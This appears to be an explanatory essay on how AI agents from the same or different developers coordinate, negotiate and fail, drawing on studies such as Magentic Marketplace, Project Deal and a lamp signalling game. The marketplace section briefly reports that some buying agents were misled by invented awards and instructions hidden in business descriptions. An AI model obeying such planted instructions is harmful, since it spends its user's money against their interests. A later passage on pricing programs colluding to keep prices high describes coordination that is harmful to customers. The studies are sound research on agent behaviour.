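| --- | --- | --- |
| First robot keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| First robot keeps right | 0 | 1 |

Suppose one developer trains its robots with copies of one another. Early on they happen to keep left slightly more often, so keeping left earns more reward, and soon they always do it. A second developer's robots come to keep right in the same way. Each developer's robots get a perfect score of 1 in its own tests, but they score 0 whenever they meet the other developer's robots. More training within each group wouldn't help, because both groups already have the highest possible score.

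Keeping left is a convention, a way of acting that works because the partner does it too. *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines two conventions as incompatible if a mixed pair scores lower, by at least a set margin, than the worse of the two matched pairs. In the corridor, both matched pairs score 1 and the mixed pair scores 0, the largest possible gap. A developer can't find this problem by testing its robots only with each other, because two conventions can work equally well in matched pairs and still be incompatible.

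The developers could correct the problem once they noticed it. If 70% of all robots keep left and robots meet at random, 58% of meetings succeed (0.7² + 0.3²). A developer whose robots keep right would raise their success rate from 30% to 70% by switching them to the left, so it would have a reason to switch even without an agreed standard. But somebody has to observe enough failures first, and a convention that a model learned in training is harder to notice than which side of a corridor a robot keeps to.

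Robots could also adapt on the spot, but only some rules work. If both switch sides after every failure, one goes from left to right while the other goes from right to left, and they stay stuck. If each chooses a side by coin toss before every attempt, each attempt has a 50% chance of success, so they need two attempts on average.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 video of two Waymo driverless cars hesitating at a narrow passage because each is trying to let the other through. Giving way works well with human drivers, who usually take the opening. Both cars came from the same company, so having a common developer doesn't guarantee that two agents will coordinate well.

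### An ambulance and two sets of rules

Hammond and colleagues tested incompatible conventions with language models. They fine-tuned two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, training each a little further on a small set of examples. One copy learned the American rule that cars move right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned the Indian rule that they move left. GPT-4 wrote the training questions and answers, and people reviewed them.

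The researchers then put the two models in simulated cars on a two-lane road, with an ambulance approaching from behind. A third model, GPT-4 Vision, described each scene in words. The two driving models, which had not practised together, each chose an action such as "move to right lane". A run counted as a failure if the two actions together blocked the ambulance.

The specialised pair failed in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%), while two ordinary GPT-3.5 models failed in 2 of 40 (5%). So models that could do the job together usually failed at it after each had learned a sensible local rule.

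The result is not surprising, because the researchers had trained the models to do opposite things. They describe the experiment as a simple illustration. They don't report a run with two American-trained models, which would have helped show whether the extra training itself caused some of the failures. Both cars used one developer's model, so the experiment shows that different training can cause such failures, but not how often it does so between models from different companies.

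The experiment supports Hammond and colleagues' complaint that developers build and test systems in isolation. A company that tested its American-trained model alone, or with its own copies, would have had no reason to withhold it. Hammond and colleagues recommend testing how well models cooperate and running open-ended simulations of many agents, then checking whether the results match what happens in real use. This check matters because even a large set of test partners is a guess about which other agents the model will meet.

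### Two agent markets

Two well-known experiments gave agents far more to do than choose whether to keep left or right. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which assistant agents bought meals or building work from agents that represented businesses. The smaller version had 33 invented customers and 99 invented businesses, and the larger had 100 and 300. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

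Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A purchase succeeded only if it included everything. The score was twice the average price of the items for a success, or zero for a failure, minus what the customer paid. If a meal cost $20 on average, buying the right one for $18 scored 22 (40 − 18) if the restaurant had the outdoor seating the customer wanted, and −18 if it didn't.

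When the researchers gave each assistant the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. The agents could find out what they needed by asking. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with longer lists of results. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 in the larger restaurant market reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

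The agents' haste is more relevant to meetings between agents with no shared history. Depending on the model and market, assistants accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, and rarely accepted the third. A business that knew this could win by answering quickly with a mediocre offer. Its agent would only need to know that the weakness is common. Some models also paid businesses that invented awards or hid instructions in their descriptions, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tricks.

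Bansal and colleagues report their results one model at a time. The results therefore show how different developers' models compare in the same job, but not whether a customer's agent does better or worse when the seller's agent comes from another developer.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had Claude agents trade real goods on behalf of 69 of the company's employees in December 2025. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a budget of $100. The agents then posted offers and haggled in the company's messaging system, with no set negotiation procedure and without checking back with anyone. One agent bought an employee the same snowboard he already owned. In the run whose deals were carried out, the agents agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

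Anthropic ran four versions of the market. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The agents traded successfully in both kinds of market, but all of them were Claude. One seller's agent welcomed the sale of some ping-pong balls to "a fellow Claude". Project Deal suggests that agents representing different people can trade with each other, but it can't show how Claude would trade with an agent from OpenAI or Google.

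### Pairs from different developers

A few studies pair models from different companies. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) asked 32 models to solve mazes on a grid six squares wide. Each model worked first alone and then with a copy of itself. When working together, each copy had a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two had to agree on every move. They could talk for up to 50 turns in any format. The researchers ran 100 such mazes per model, and at least 50 for each pair of different models they tried.

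Nearly every model did worse when paired with a copy of itself than when working alone, including some that solved mazes alone almost perfectly. One exchange between two copies of xAI's Grok 3 shows how this could happen. The first gave positions as row then column, and the second read them as column then row. The start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order, so neither agent had an early sign of the mismatch.

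Two copies of the same model can misunderstand each other despite having the same training, so differences between developers' agents don't explain every failure. In the mixed pairs, the result depended heavily on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 tended to begin by defining its coordinates, stating where the maze started and asking for the missing squares. The weaker GPT-4.1 mini explained the symbols but proposed no system for naming squares. A good opening message can therefore partly make up for two agents' lack of practice together.

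Mixed pairs did even better in a Stanford study, *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026). Two agents shared a stock of materials such as wood and stone, and each had private projects that turned certain materials into points. Each agent could send up to five messages before they decided separately what to take. If together they took more of any material than there was, both got nothing for that round.

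The researchers paired Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash in every combination, for 720 games of four rounds. They varied how much the agents' projects competed for the same materials. The table shows each pair's combined points as a percentage of the most the pair could have earned.

| Pair | Strong competition | Some competition | Compatible projects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
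| Two GPT-5 mini | 68.2% | 85.6% | 94.0% |
| Two Sonnet 4.5 | 63.7% | 79.4% | 91.1% |
| Two Qwen 3.5 | 56.8% | 61.2% | 76.1% |
| Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini | 79.8% | 89.7% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 | 74.0% | 77.4% | 87.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8% | 74.1% | 85.1% |

Mixed pairs scored above the average of the two same-model pairs in all nine cases, which suggests that unfamiliarity did little harm here. Sonnet and GPT-5 mini, for example, earned 79.8% together under strong competition, while the two models averaged about 66% when each was paired with its own copy. Yao and colleagues think that differences in behaviour may help when goals compete. Two copies may well press the same demand at the same moment, much as the two Waymo cars both gave way.

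Bargaining studies suggest the opposite. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), most models, though not GPT-4o mini, reached a deal more often with a partner from the same series. The effect was strongest for Google's Gemini models, and the paper suggests that similar training might make negotiating styles more compatible. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports the same pattern, including the GPT-4o mini exception, but it is probably a later version of the same work, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. A high deal rate also isn't always good for both sides, because a buyer's agent that accepted any price would always reach a deal.

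In these studies, how well a pair of agents does seems to depend more on the task, the models' ability and whether they can talk than on whether the same company made both. The studies don't support a general rule that mixed pairs do worse. But the agents were mostly bare models with similar instructions. Commercial agents differ more from one another because their developers add tools, memory and company rules.

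### Whether similar training text is enough

Language models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text, so they might share many human conventions, just as two strangers who grew up in Britain will both keep left without discussing it. The ordinary GPT-3.5 models rarely blocked the ambulance, which fits this idea, although they were copies of one model rather than models from different companies.

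Hayler and colleagues tested this with a two-player game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall. Bob can't see the animal, but he can see a lamp that Alice may turn on without losing points. Together they gain 10 points if Bob guesses the animal correctly and lose 10 if he doesn't. Alice can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, which lets Bob see the animal and guarantees them a total of 5. Either player can instead end the game, which earns them a point or less. The two can't talk or agree in advance on what the lamp means.

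Let *q* be the chance that Bob reads the lamp as Alice intends. Using the lamp is then worth 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10 on average, which is more than the 5 from removing the wall only if *q* is above 75%. Nothing connects a lit lamp with a cat rather than a dog, so Alice should remove the wall unless she has a good reason to expect Bob to understand her signal.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently used a lit lamp to mean a cat. In one game it noted that this choice was arbitrary but made it anyway, hoping to score 10. Its partner, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, decided that a lit lamp naturally meant a dog. Pairs of models from different developers averaged well below the safe 5 points. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually took the safe option, so the failures weren't simply due to a lack of ability. Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove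 the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

Even a model's idea of what is natural may change with what it is told about its partner. When told that its partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of games, down from about 75%. Knowing this should have helped if both copies had the same convention in mind. Instead, GPT-5.2 turned the lamp on for both animals, which gave Bob no information.

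In other games, similar text did help. When the natural choice was to match A with 1 and C with 2, models from five developers agreed almost perfectly without talking. They also did about as well as people at a game that relied on everyday ways of interpreting hints. But alphabetical order can change with the language. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat), so an agent that reads a website in German could arrive at the opposite code.

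Agents can also fail to coordinate when there are two sensible conventions to follow. In another game, agents had to choose the same lever. One lever paid slightly more than the rest, and a big red arrow marked another. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payment, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its runs. Both choices were reasonable, but a pair with one of each model would have failed. Similar training text is therefore most useful when it suggests one obvious answer. This is consistent with earlier findings that models often make the same mistakes, because two models can share many errors and still choose different conventions.

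Agents can't talk in these games, but real agents often can. When two agents have the same goal, neither has a reason to lie, so one can announce its plan and the other can follow it. Yao and colleagues found that messages raised the average score of same-model pairs with compatible projects from 56.8% to 87.2%. Talking doesn't solve every problem, as the confusion over rows and columns shows, and two cars that meet at a junction may not have time to talk.

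Hayler and colleagues also tried giving all the agents the same short set of principles, telling them to avoid any action that relied on an arbitrary convention. With these, pairs of models from different developers consistently removed the wall and collected their 5 points. The principles reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five of nine for GPT-5.2, each playing with a copy of itself. In some of the other games, the principles made the agents too cautious, so partners who could have worked out a code over several rounds kept choosing the safe option. The principles helped much less when agents wrote a program in advance to play for them. Still, rival firms could agree on a paragraph of principles far more easily than exchange their agents.

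### When the principals want different things

Two agents can understand each other perfectly and still serve people who want different things. Hammond and colleagues use "miscoordination" for failures between agents with the same goal. They use "conflict" for cases where agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one side and worse for neither. It is conflict, for example, if a seller would accept $40 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay $60, but their agents both hold out until the sale collapses, which a shared vocabulary wouldn't have prevented.

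In the Stanford game, the most two agents could earn together under strong competition was half the sum of what each could have earned with all the materials to itself. If each could have made 100 points alone, they could make only 100 between them. A pair that scored 100% in the table would still have had to settle who got how much. The agents were no worse at talking under strong competition, but they had more to disagree about. Pairs took too much, and so earned nothing, in 24.7% of these rounds, compared with 6.9% when their projects were compatible.

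Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, though the lamp game gives some reason to doubt this. Conflict could get worse, because a more capable agent may also be better at exploiting its partner. Better coordination is sometimes harmful, as when pricing programs learn to keep prices high at customers' expense.

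An agent can close a deal smoothly and still leave the person it represents worse off than a better agent would have. In Project Deal, the same seller sold the same broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did. Across the items that sold at least twice, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, against a median price of $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

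When agents bargain, the outcome may also depend more on the seller's model than on the buyer's. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) paired different models as buyer and seller. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, switching the buyer's model changed the study's measure of price reductions by at most 2.6%. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, switching the seller's model changed it by up to 14.9%. If that holds for current models, a shop could gain more from a better agent than its customers could.

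People may not notice when their agent is the weaker one. Participants in Project Deal rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. They had seen the results of all four markets, whereas a real customer would see only what her own agent had agreed to.
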